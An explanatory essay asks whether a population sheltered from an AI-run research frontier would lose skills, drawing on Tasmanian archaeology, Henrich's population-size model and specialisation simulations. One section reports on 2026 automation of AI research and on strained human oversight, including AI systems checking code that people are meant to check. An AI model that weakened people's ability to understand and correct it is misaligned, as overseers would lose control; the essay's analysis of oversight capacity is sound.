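# Would Humans Sheltered from an AI-Run Frontier Lose Their Cumulative Culture?

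## What it would mean to shelter people from an AI-run frontier

Some proposals for a future with very capable AI would reserve a territory or an economy for people, while AI systems do research and production outside it. The people inside would live largely by their own work and under their own institutions. Anthropologists, historians and researchers who study automation have evidence on whether people could keep that up for generations.

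In 2060, a region of two million people might have farms, schools, courts, hospitals and a university. Beyond its border, AI systems would design the drugs, run the chip plants and decide which experiments to do next, with hardly any humans taking part. That outside economy is an AI-run frontier, meaning leading-edge research, engineering and production that AI systems mostly do and direct. The region is a sheltered community, a group of people who live apart from the frontier, by choice or by arrangement, and take no part in its work. Trucks would bring in medicines and machine parts, and a treaty would give the region's council the right to inspect what the AI systems are doing.

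After a century, these people might have forgotten how to do things their grandparents did. Their courts and schools might survive in name while fewer and fewer people knew how to run them. Their inspectors might have full legal powers at the border but not understand what they were inspecting. Or none of this might happen, and two million people with good schools might keep their skills and add to them.

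### What a community has to keep

Spectacles are cheap and ordinary, but no single person could make a modern pair starting from sand, ore and oil. One person has to make clear glass or plastic, and another has to grind it to fit a particular eye, which a third has measured with an instrument built by a fourth. The frame needs hinges with tiny screws, which require steel and a machine to cut the threads. The knowledge also took centuries to develop. Reading glasses appeared in Italy in the late thirteenth century, lenses for short sight in the fifteenth, and lenses for astigmatism only in the nineteenth.

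Knowledge of this sort is part of cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people build up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent alone. In their review *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, Derex and Mesoudi (2020) trace it to selective learning, in which people copy what works from others, improve it slightly and pass it on. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) define culture more broadly, as the creation and spread of traditions through learning from others, and reserve "cumulative" for cases where some measure of performance improves over time.

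They describe an experiment with homing pigeons that shows a simple version of the process. Two birds flew home together many times. The experimenters then replaced one with a bird that did not know the route, let the new pair fly together, replaced the more experienced bird, and kept repeating this. The routes grew more direct over successive pairs, although the later pairs had no member in common with the first. The improvement lasted because each newcomer flew for a while with a bird that had already learned a route.

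People need that overlap as well, so it matters how many of them can learn a skill from one another. That number is the effective population for the skill, and it can be far smaller than the census population. The region of two million might have thirty lens grinders. If fifteen work in each of two towns and the two groups never meet, each town has an effective population of fifteen for lens grinding. Derex and Mesoudi distinguish structural barriers, where people never come into contact, from behavioural ones, where they meet but will not share what they know, for example because a skill is hard and they are unwilling to teach it. In the models they review, a large effective population protects a skill because having more learners makes it more likely that someone will equal or surpass the previous generation's best practitioner. Tests of that idea against the toolkits of real societies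 have given mixed results.

A manual can record the curve of a lens, the grade of abrasive and the order of the steps for grinding it. An apprentice learns at the bench how hard to press and what the glass sounds like shortly before it cracks. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. People pass it on through practice and personal contact, and nobody has fully written it down. A library can keep the manual for centuries, but if the last grinder retires without an apprentice, the next generation must rediscover the rest by trial and error.

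Rediscovering missing knowledge can take a long time. Whiten and colleagues describe how people in the United States moved wild bighorn sheep into areas where the species had disappeared. Established herds follow the spring growth uphill from one patch of fresh grazing to the next. The transplanted sheep did not, because they lacked the knowledge of the place that earlier herds had accumulated. Their descendants took decades, and several generations, to recover the skill. People can also learn from written records, so the case is a poor guide to how fast they would recover, but it does show that a population can be able to learn and still lack the knowledge its predecessors built up.

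### Three outcomes and two routes to them

The word "decline" covers at least three things that could happen to the region.

A sheltered society suffers an absolute loss if it can no longer do something it once could, such as make spectacles after its last lens grinder dies.

A sheltered society suffers a relative lag if it keeps or improves its abilities but falls behind others. For example, its lens grinders could make better spectacles in 2100 than in 2060, while the AI systems outside have learned to regrow a damaged retina.

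A sheltered community's oversight capacity is its ability to understand, check and correct what AI systems do, including the authority to act on what it finds. The community loses this capacity if its doctors can no longer tell whether an AI system's retina treatment is safe, or if they can tell but nobody outside has to listen to them.

A community could suffer any of these without the others. Relative lag is almost certain wherever the frontier moves faster than the people beside it, but lag alone doesn't take away anything they already have. Absolute loss can happen without lag, because whole societies drop a skill together when something better replaces it. Few people in any rich country can shoe a horse, for example, and few miss the skill. Such a loss becomes serious when the replacement stops working or somebody withholds it.

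Oversight capacity behaves differently because people have to measure it against the thing they oversee. A region that preserved every human skill from 2026 would have no absolute loss, but it might still be unable to oversee a system built in 2080. Lag can therefore weaken oversight, though the connection is loose because checking a thing often takes less skill than making it. A patient can test her new lenses by reading the bottom line of an eye chart, without knowing how to grind them, but she cannot learn from the chart whether their coating will harm her in ten years. Much of the disagreement about overseeing AI is about how many of its products can be checked as easily as the sharpness of a lens, and how many could have harmful effects that such a simple test would miss.

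People can also lose authority while keeping their knowledge. If a region has first-rate engineers but no right to enter the data centres, it has lost its capacity for oversight even though it has not fallen behind in any field.

The two main routes to these outcomes are isolation from other learners and dependence on machines. When the border closes, the effective population shrinks to those inside, and skills that few people practise become fragile. Dependence on machines gives people less reason to practise, however much contact they have with one another. The result is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the job. A sheltered community that received its medicines and machine parts from the frontier would face both isolation and dependence at once.

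If a machine answers the questions that colleagues used to answer, people stop learning from one another even when they share an office, and the effective population falls although nobody has left. Something like this may already be happening inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Requests for help in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other channel run by people that had picked them up. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* regretted the loss of small favours between colleagues, each of which had created a little mutual awareness. OpenAI's researchers now have fewer of the exchanges through which they once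 learned troubleshooting from each other, but OpenAI counted questions and did not measure skills, and the researchers may well have used the time they saved to learn something harder.

### How far AI runs the frontier at the end of 2026

In the imagined scenario, AI systems both do the frontier's work and direct it. At the leading AI companies in 2026, AI systems do much of the work, but people still direct most of it.

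Google DeepMind gave figures on its use of AI in coding in its October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported seeing no significant end-to-end acceleration in AI research and development, and said some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

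Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities. In this process, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. Ten days earlier, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he had said on the company's podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and ran experiments with it. He added that a complete cycle without human intervention was still far off, and he told the Financial Times that the company did not intend to abandon human supervision.

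It is hard to reconcile agents being a major factor with there being no significant acceleration. Agents could be speeding up some steps while slower ones limit the overall pace. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck. The laboratory may also have changed between the report and the interview. Google has not disclosed how much of its recent progress came from automated research, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

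The other two leading American companies describe much the same division of labour. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent effort than human labour. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of an automated research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

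Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026. Engineers there supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one experiment, the company gave Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

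People may soon lose even the choice of direction. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the human's 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, both percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers in general, and the rise between them is more informative.

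These numbers all come from companies describing their own software and AI research, so they do not measure how far AI directs drug trials or steelmaking. Within AI research, a frontier that AI mostly directs is still a projection, though the companies are openly working towards it.

Oversight is already under strain among people who work with these systems every day. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software because code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for revision. This shows a shortage of reviewers' time and does not prove that they are losing their skill. One Anthropic employee came closer to describing a loss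 of understanding, telling the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change before it goes in, and estimates that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This makes the software safer, but it also gives more of the checking to the kind of system that people are supposed to check.

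Specialists disagree about where automated AI research will lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a report on a workshop on the subject, says that some observers expect a rapid acceleration that would make it harder for people to understand and control AI, while others see the same tools as a mundane extension of existing software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether oversight can keep pace, and proposes metrics that would.

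The people who steer and correct AI systems in 2026 learned how to do it by working at the frontier. A sheltered community, by definition, has no such people unless it sends some members to work there or finds another way to train them.

### What a historical case must share with a sheltered community

No community has yet lived beside an AI-run frontier, so the evidence has to come from people who lived apart from something else. The strength of that evidence depends on how each case compares with a community sheltered from AI in population, contact, written records, and who supplied its goods.

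The relevant population is the effective one, meaning the number of people who share a skill. Derex and Mesoudi point out that a census figure is a misleading measure of this because human groups usually belong to wide networks of exchange. Tasmania had a small population and no such network after the sea cut it off from Australia. Its history could therefore be much more relevant to the sheltered region's thirty lens grinders than to the region's thousands of schoolteachers.

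Goods, texts and people can each cross a border without the others. Tokugawa Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries but never ended it altogether. The difference between restricting contact and ending it matters because, in the simulations that Derex and Mesoudi review, more migration between groups protects skills in much the same way as a larger population does. Very frequent contact can also do harm, since groups that become alike have fewer different ideas to combine. Historical cases may be a poor guide to AI, because no neighbour in history could have given every child in a community a patient private teacher, and an AI-run frontier perhaps could.

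A people without writing loses everything about a craft when its last practitioner dies. The region in 2060 would have libraries, so losses among such peoples probably overstate the danger to the region. A literate community that kept its documents and still lost a skill is a closer match, and we can also use it to estimate how much of the skill was tacit.

The supply of goods is the easiest of the four to overlook. People who must make their own tools have a strong reason to teach toolmaking, and they notice at once if they fail. If the tools come from outside, people can forget how to make them without going short, as long as deliveries continue. Isolated peoples of the past mostly had no supplier, so they went without when they lost a skill. People in the sheltered region would have one, and might not discover what they had forgotten until the deliveries stopped.

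## Tasmania after the sea cut it off

For about ten thousand years, the people of Tasmania had no known contact with anyone beyond their island. They have become the standard example of a society that lost skills because too few people remained to learn them from one another. Archaeologists agree that the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools during that time, but disagree about almost everything else, including whether they gave up any difficult skills.

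The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the fullest argument for cultural loss in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), drawing heavily on excavations by the Australian archaeologist Rhys Jones. People probably walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across a land bridge exposed when the ice age lowered the sea. Rising water flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gap widened over several thousand years from about 60 kilometres to 200, and Tasmania shrank by roughly two-fifths, to four-fifths the size of Ireland.

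About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, by Jones's estimate. Henrich puts the effective population for a typical craft at about 800. He halves the total because men and women did different work, halves it again to exclude children, and subtracts a fifth for older people unlikely to take up anything new. He treats the whole island as one pool of learners because Tasmanian groups seem to have shared know-how readily. Eight hundred is small for an entire people, but far more than the thirty lens grinders in the imagined region of 2060.

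### Bone tools and fish bones

In the 1960s, Jones dug into shell middens in the island's northwest. These are heaps of shells, bones and broken tools that people left where they ate. At Rocky Cape, layers about 7,000 years old held three stone tools for every bone tool. In layers about 4,000 years old the ratio was fifteen to one, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Bone tools also disappeared at other sites on the island. The date is approximate, since Henrich gives figures between 3,000 and 3,800 years ago and some of his critics prefer 4,000. European observers who tried to record the Tasmanians' belongings never mentioned a bone tool.

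Jones calculated that fish supplied about 21% of the Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, less than seals but three times as much as wallabies. Fish bones then grew scarcer, and by about 3,800 years ago they too had disappeared from sites all over the island, while the proportions of other foods hardly changed.

Early European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were astonished to see them haul in huge catches of fish and refused in disgust to eat any. Henrich thinks the disgust resulted from the end of fishing rather than causing it, because people who have never learned to eat cold, slimy animals tend to find them revolting. The Tasmanians accepted the visitors' bread but refused their butter.

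Stone tools, by contrast, became smaller and finer, and people brought the stone for them from farther away, so any decline in Tasmania did not affect everything.

### Tools lost and tools never made

At European contact, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and stones. Henrich lists what they had probably either lost or never developed: bone tools, cold-weather clothing, tools with handles, fish-hooks, fishing spears, barbed spears, fish traps, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

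Bone tools are the only tools the Tasmanians certainly lost. Wood and fibre usually rot, so the middens are a poor guide to whether earlier Tasmanians had nets or boomerangs. If people on the mainland invented something after the strait opened, the Tasmanians fell behind them but didn't lose a tool they once had. Henrich finds falling behind as puzzling as losing a tool, because a useful tool is missing either way.

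Warm clothing is harder to classify. Tasmanians lived through the coldest part of the ice age, and wear marks on some of their bone tools suggest that they used them to make clothes. At European contact they wore wallaby skins slung over the shoulders and tied with scraps, and they smeared grease or ochre on their bare skin. People across the strait wore possum-skin cloaks. The Tasmanians may have once made better clothes and then stopped, but this is inferred from tools and climate rather than from any garment. Jones also suspected that they had forgotten how to make fire. Henrich accepts that a later study by Beth Gott put this in serious doubt, and thinks that at least some groups could still make it.

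The contrast with the mainland was smaller than Henrich first claimed. He wrote that Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced that figure to Jones, who had compared the Tasmanians' tools with a rough guess at the combined total for several mainland peoples. Systematic counts exist for five Aboriginal populations, but they cover only tools for getting food, which is why the Tasmanian figure is 11 rather than 24.

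| Population | Food-getting tools | Parts in those tools | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. That is fair for the number of tools, but the gap in parts is larger than they allow, since the Pitapita had more than four times as many as the Tasmanians. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, whose ranking Henrich relies on, also scored toolkits by their tools and parts. Among 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi of northern Australia for the lowest score. Among the six peoples from temperate climates, the next simplest toolkit scored more than twice as high as the Tasmanian one. Mainland peoples therefore had more elaborate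 tools, but not hundreds more of them.

### Isolation, chance or good sense

Henrich attributes Tasmania's loss of skills to the fall in its effective population. In his theory, learners copy the most skilled person they can find but usually end up slightly worse, so a skill decays once there are too few learners for one of them to match the expert. Skills that are hard to copy decline first, while easier ones can keep improving.

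This would explain why stonework got better while bone tools disappeared. It would also explain why Tasmanian women still dived for crustaceans in cold water, which takes strength and a lot of practice but, Henrich suggests, depends less on copying an expert carefully. The lost technologies may never have returned for the same reason. Someone might well have reinvented the fish-hook, but with too few people to copy it well, it would have been lost again without leaving a trace.

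However, Henrich devised the theory with Tasmania in mind, so its fit with the Tasmanian record does not test it independently. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich, objects that the theory relies on Tasmanian data for support but contradicts data from other hunter-gatherers.

Tasmanians could also have lost a tool by chance. Suppose that eight of ten adults make barbed spears and two make plain ones. If those two happen to teach more of the children, plain spears can spread even though barbed ones work better, and a few such accidents in a row could eliminate the barbed spear in a small population. Henrich doubts that this happened in Tasmania. People who lost a tool by accident could invent it again, so the middens should show tools vanishing and returning, but nothing returned in more than three thousand years. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is limited, because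 the middens document only the disappearance of bone tools and fish bones.

Other archaeologists thought the Tasmanians had made sensible choices. Henrich reports that Harry Allen argued fishing was not worth the trouble at that latitude, where people had plenty of seals and mutton-birds, and that Ron Vanderwal argued grease and ochre may have protected people better than clothes as the climate cooled.

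Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with people who lived in similar or worse weather. Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lies ten degrees farther south than southern Tasmania and has similar cold wind and vegetation. The Yahgan and Ona there were also nomads who ate seals, shellfish and birds, but they had much more equipment. They fished with baited lines, nets and barbed spears. They hunted with bows, slings and a harpoon with a detachable head attached to a line, and they sewed capes, leggings and sealskin moccasins. They also used grease and ochre, but in addition to clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. If the cold had made clothing and fishing a waste of effort in Tasmania, it should have done the same in Tierra del Fuego.

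The comparison is strong evidence against any explanation that depends on climate alone, but weaker evidence for isolation. The Fuegians fit Henrich's theory because they were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger peoples to the north, whose baskets, cradles and clothes resembled theirs. *Ancient genomes in South Patagonia reveal population movements* (2020) links movements of people in the region with changes in technology, so some tools may have arrived with migrants who already knew how to make them. But the Fuegians lacked fish-hooks, fish traps, pottery and spear-throwers, and Henrich suggests that their partial isolation might explain this too. Comparing two places will not settle much if the tools the Fuegians had can be explained by contact and the missing ones by isolation.

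His second comparison is with the Tiwi. About 5,500 of them lived on two islands 50 kilometres off Australia's tropical north coast, and they had so little contact with the mainland that they apparently believed it was the land of the dead. Their climate was completely different from Tasmania's, but their toolkit was just as simple, as one would expect if isolation were responsible. But tropical foragers in Oswalt's ranking generally have simpler tools than temperate ones, so the Tiwi result is less surprising than the Tasmanian one. The ranking also describes the Tiwi at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether they had lost anything.

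### Who caught the fish

The archaeologist Everett Bassett questioned whether the Tasmanians had caught the fish. He argued that the sizes and species in Jones's layers match what seals eat, so the fish may have come from the stomachs of seals that the Tasmanians killed and cut up at the site. Jones and Sarah Colley had concluded from the species at Rocky Cape that people did catch the fish. The remains included up to 30 species but not the ones easiest to spear, which suggested that people had used baited or tidal traps.

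Henrich replies that fish bones stop appearing in the middens, while seal bones continue up to European contact. This is a problem for Bassett's argument unless the Tasmanians began gutting their seals elsewhere. The historian Rebe Taylor has pointed to records suggesting that some Tasmanians were still eating fish when Europeans arrived. Collard and colleagues think both Bassett's and Taylor's arguments have problems, but that together they rule out treating the loss of fishing as a fact.

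Henrich says that his theory survives even if the Tasmanians never fished, because it would be just as odd that they never started. That assumes fishing would have been good for them. Collard and colleagues cite Claes Andersson and Dwight Read's argument that seals and shellfish already supplied enough protein and that fish contain no carbohydrates, so catching them might not have been worth the effort. They add that the first farmers in Britain ate no seafood, even near the coast, and that the British population seems to have grown rapidly at the time. The Fuegians also had seals and shellfish but fished anyway, so having enough other food cannot fully explain why the Tasmanians did not. Still, the British farmers show that people can thrive without fish, and the missing fish bones do not prove that the Tasmanians were worse off.

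### Bone points and bark canoes

Everyone accepts that the Tasmanians gave up bone points, but Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that they lost a difficult skill. People made the points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. One from Oatlands, about 6,000 years old, was made from the leg bone of a kangaroo or wallaby.

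The Tasmanians continued to make things that were harder to produce than bone points, including baskets, waterproof shelters, bark canoes and pierced-shell necklaces. They also mined, processed and distributed ochre, and had to learn many songs, dances and creation stories. According to Henrich's theory, a shrinking pool of learners should lose the hardest skills first. Vaesen and colleagues reason that if enough people remained to keep building canoes, enough remained to keep making bone points. No other type of artefact has clearly disappeared from the record, so they see no loss for the theory to explain.

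The two sides describe the same canoes differently. Henrich calls them crude canoe-rafts, which women often had to pull along while swimming in cold water, and compares them with the Yahgan's durable sewn boats and paddles. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, and Collard and colleagues show a replica 4.7 metres long to illustrate how complicated they were to build. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a boat can be difficult to build and still perform worse than another. But Henrich's theory is about how hard a skill is to learn, and by that measure the critics have the better argument.

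Their own explanation is that people no longer needed bone points, perhaps because they had stopped making certain clothes. But if the points were for sewing skins, the Tasmanians also gave up sewing, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. It is also unclear why people on a cool island would stop needing warm clothes. The end of the ice age doesn't explain this well, because it came thousands of years before the last bone tools, and Vanderwal believed that the climate was cooling again.

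Henrich also describes a gradual fall in the number, variety and quality of bone tools over about five thousand years. The fall in quality looks like a loss of skill, but people may have taken less care over tools they rarely used. To choose between these explanations, archaeologists would need to know how well people made the later bone points and what they used them for.

Henrich and eight co-authors replied to Vaesen and colleagues the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They defended the theory at length but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying it needed a detailed review of the evidence. No such paper is easy to find ten years later. They also wrote that little in the theory depends on this one example, because evidence from other societies and laboratory experiments also supports it. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*,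 reject the claim that population size is the main driver of cultural complexity, but they accept that it may be one cause among several. Isolation could have been a contributing cause in Tasmania, but the archaeology neither establishes this nor rules it out.

### How slowly the tools disappeared

Even if Henrich is right, the Tasmanians lost their skills very slowly. They made their last bone tools about six thousand years after the sea flooded the land bridge, which is well over two hundred generations. A region that closed its border in 2060 and forgot things at that pace would lose little in its first century. But Henrich's own theory implies that a skill like grinding lenses would decay faster, because it is much harder to learn than sharpening a bone and far fewer people would be doing it.

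The region's people could also relearn a lost skill from libraries or neighbours, which the Tasmanians did not have. But deliveries from outside could keep them from noticing the loss, which could not happen to the Tasmanians because they made everything they used.

### A record made during colonisation

The written evidence about the Tasmanians comes from the people who were taking their land. Britain began to colonise the island in 1803. The journals of George Augustus Robinson, a major source on Tasmanian life, date from 1829 to 1834. By then violence and disease had killed most of the population, and Robinson was working for the colonial government, which removed the survivors to islands in Bass Strait. People who are fleeing carry less and practise fewer crafts, so a list of 24 items may leave out things their parents had made. This possibility weakens any argument based on what Europeans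 did not see, but it cannot explain the missing bone tools, which disappeared from the middens thousands of years earlier.

Beyond the loss of tools, Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania, an idea Henrich explicitly rejects. Henrich's theory assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and predicts the loss of particular skills that are hard to copy, not a general decline. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, a more recent article, makes a similar point about present-day hunter-gatherers. It attributes differences in what they make to how knowledge spreads and disappears and to practical matters such as food, available materials and how often they move, not to differences in mental capacity.

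Aboriginal Tasmanians live today, though colonists destroyed much of their society and popular accounts have sometimes treated them as a vanished people. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes a society that lasted until its "abrupt destruction by the modern world". Colonisation interrupted canoe-making, so Rex Greeno, an Aboriginal Tasmanian, worked from early historical accounts to build the 4.7-metre replica canoe.

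## The population-size model of skill loss and its critics

Whatever happened in Tasmania, Henrich's explanation would apply to any skill that people learn by copying one another, including grinding lenses and setting bones. The explanation rests on a short piece of algebra. His critics mostly accept the algebra but dispute its assumptions, such as those about whom people copy and how rarely a pupil equals the master.

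### From one generation to the next

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the previous one. This is an extreme form of skill-biased copying, which means learning from the most skilled people one can observe. Most learners end up less skilled than the expert, but a few do better through luck, a fortunate mistake or a successful experiment.

Whether the skill improves depends on its effective population (N), how far the typical learner falls short of the expert (α), and how widely learners' results vary (β).

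In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), a reply to one of his critics, Henrich imagines a grandmaster of archery who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices. After training, the typical novice scores about 30, so α is 120, and Henrich sets β at 20. The best student then becomes grandmaster for the next class. Henrich asks what would happen if each class had only ten students, but leaves the answer to the reader.

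Copying the best person raises the average, and copying badly lowers it. On Henrich's assumptions, the best of N people is typically β × ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. In a class of 1,000 this comes to 20 × 6.9, or 138 points, so perfect copying would raise the average by 138. But the typical student falls 120 points short of the grandmaster. The average shortfall is slightly smaller, α − 0.577β or about 108 points, because a few students do extremely well. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's main equation:

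change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The average therefore rises by about 30 points, and the best student in the class should score about 180. In a class of ten, the best student is only 46 points above the average, which is too little to make up for the loss. The top score falls to about 88 in the first class and 25 in the second, and by the third, no student can expect to hit the target.

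The threshold population, written N*, is the value of N at which the gain and the loss cancel out:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Here e is about 2.718. The archers' threshold is 227, so larger classes improve on their teachers and smaller ones decline.

The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Henrich also tried a different curve and got much the same pattern. Andersson and Read report that Krist Vaesen, another critic, also found this pattern with an ordinary bell curve, though with a lower risk of loss.

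### Why hard skills decay while simple ones improve

The threshold depends on the ratio of α to β, and grows about 2.7-fold each time the ratio rises by 1. The ratio is high for a skill that is hard to copy and that people tend to get wrong in the same way. Varied results help because a skill improves only if somebody outdoes the expert, and nobody will if every apprentice makes the same mistake, such as pressing too hard on the lens.

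Suppose a pool of 4,000 learners shrinks to 800, Henrich's estimate for a typical Tasmanian craft. If β is 1, skills of different difficulty would change as follows each generation.

| α/β | Threshold population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

A skill with a ratio of 8 improves in a population of 4,000 but decays if the population falls to 800. A skill with a ratio of 5 still improves at 800, only more slowly.

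However, the fall to 800 turns progress into decay only for skills with ratios between about 7.3 and 8.9. Easier skills are safe at both sizes, and harder ones were already decaying among the 4,000. Andersson and Read consider this a serious weakness, because Henrich's explanation works only if a society has skills close to the hardest it can sustain, and they doubt that foragers do. Each band of a few dozen people must have all the skills it lives by, so almost anyone who grows up there must be able to learn them. Andersson and Read accept that societies with specialised crafts may be different, because specialisation divides people into smaller pools, each of which must be large enough to sustain its craft. A modern sheltered community would also have specialised crafts.

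### Ten million people cut off from eight billion

Suppose a sheltered community of 10 million people loses contact with a world of 8 billion. The hardest skill that N learners can sustain has a ratio of 0.577 + ln N. If everyone learns the skill, this limit falls only from about 23.4 to 16.7. Henrich's graph of thresholds covers ratios from about 4 to 9, so 10 million learners would be too few only for a skill that was extraordinarily hard to copy.

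If only 10,000 specialists worldwide practise a skill, the community's proportional share is about 12, and the limit falls from 9.8 to 3.1. This drop of 6.7 is the same as in the previous case, because both populations shrink to one eight-hundredth of their former size. But here it covers almost the whole range on Henrich's graph, so nearly every skill in that range that 10,000 people could sustain would start to decay among 12.

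These figures are only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured α and β for surgery, chip-making or any similar skill. The community could also train more specialists than its share. Having 100 instead of 12 would raise the limit to 5.2, but would leave fewer people for other occupations.

### Dividing knowledge among guilds

Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations that divide their knowledge among guilds, which share no tools with each other. People invent tools at a fixed rate, and about one new tool in ten catches on. Guilds forget tools by chance, and forget more often when they have few members or many tools to remember. The simulation does not include experts or pupils who fall short of them.

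An undivided population of 1,000 levels off at about 2,850 tools. Ten guilds of 100 people each reach a combined total of about 3,540, because each person has to remember only a fraction of the total. When both populations are cut to 200, the undivided one keeps about 850 tools (30%), while the ten guilds, now with 20 members each, keep about 170 (5%).

The tool repertoires of small guilds were unstable even when the population did not change. A ten-person guild's repertoire ranged from no tools to twelve, while a 1,000-person guild's varied by only about 7%.

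Very small populations do better without guilds, because doubling the membership of a group of fewer than about 170 people more than doubles its number of tools. The best number of guilds for 1,000 people is four. When Ben-Oren and colleagues gave each population roughly its best number, the contrast was even greater. A population of 2,500 in ten guilds kept 1% of its tools after falling to 200, while an undivided population of 300 kept 68%. However, the larger population had also lost a much bigger share of its people, so guilds do not account for the whole difference.

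The simulation may understate the danger of specialisation, because its guilds are all the same size and all have survivors, whereas a real community might lose its only eye surgeon. The simulation may also overstate the danger, because its people stay in ten guilds after the crash. A real community could merge some crafts and move apprentices into the ones it needed most.

The Norse settlement in Greenland lasted from 986 until the late fifteenth century and had several thousand inhabitants at its height. Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that it might have been too small to sustain a specialised way of life once it lost touch with other Norse people. They did not test this idea against evidence from the settlement, and historians have offered many other explanations for its end.

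### Copying parents or the majority

The most persistent objection to Henrich's model is that people do not all copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues cite simulations that Vaesen ran in 2012. Population size had no effect on skill when learners copied the majority. When they copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues also found no effect when children copied only their parents, which several field studies suggest is the main way people learn in small-scale societies.

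Henrich had allowed for parents in his original paper. If people copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes:

change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Parental copying slows any change but doesn't move the threshold, so a skill that would have decayed still decays. Population size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero, meaning that learners copy only their parents. Henrich and colleagues point out that Vaesen's simulations of this case therefore only confirm what the equation already implied.

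But this version assumes that parents pass on their skills with no average loss, since average skill stays constant when everyone copies their parents (p = 0). If children fell as far short of their parents as they do of experts, the same steps would give an average change in skill of −α + β(0.577 + p ln N). For a skill with a ratio of 8, copying parents half the time would then raise the threshold from about 1,670 to nearly 3 million, and few societies could have developed such a difficult skill in the first place. Henrich is right that copying parents does not remove the effect of population size. But unless parents are much better teachers than experts, he is wrong that it does not change the threshold.

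Field evidence suggests that p is above zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that children first learn from their parents and later copy other people who are clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that boys and young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. The anthropologist Robert Aunger found that adults' food taboos in the Congo Basin did not match those of their parents, although people there tend to say they learned what they know from their parents. The taboos are weaker evidence than the elephant hunting because they show that people learn from others besides their parents, but not that they seek out the most skilled.

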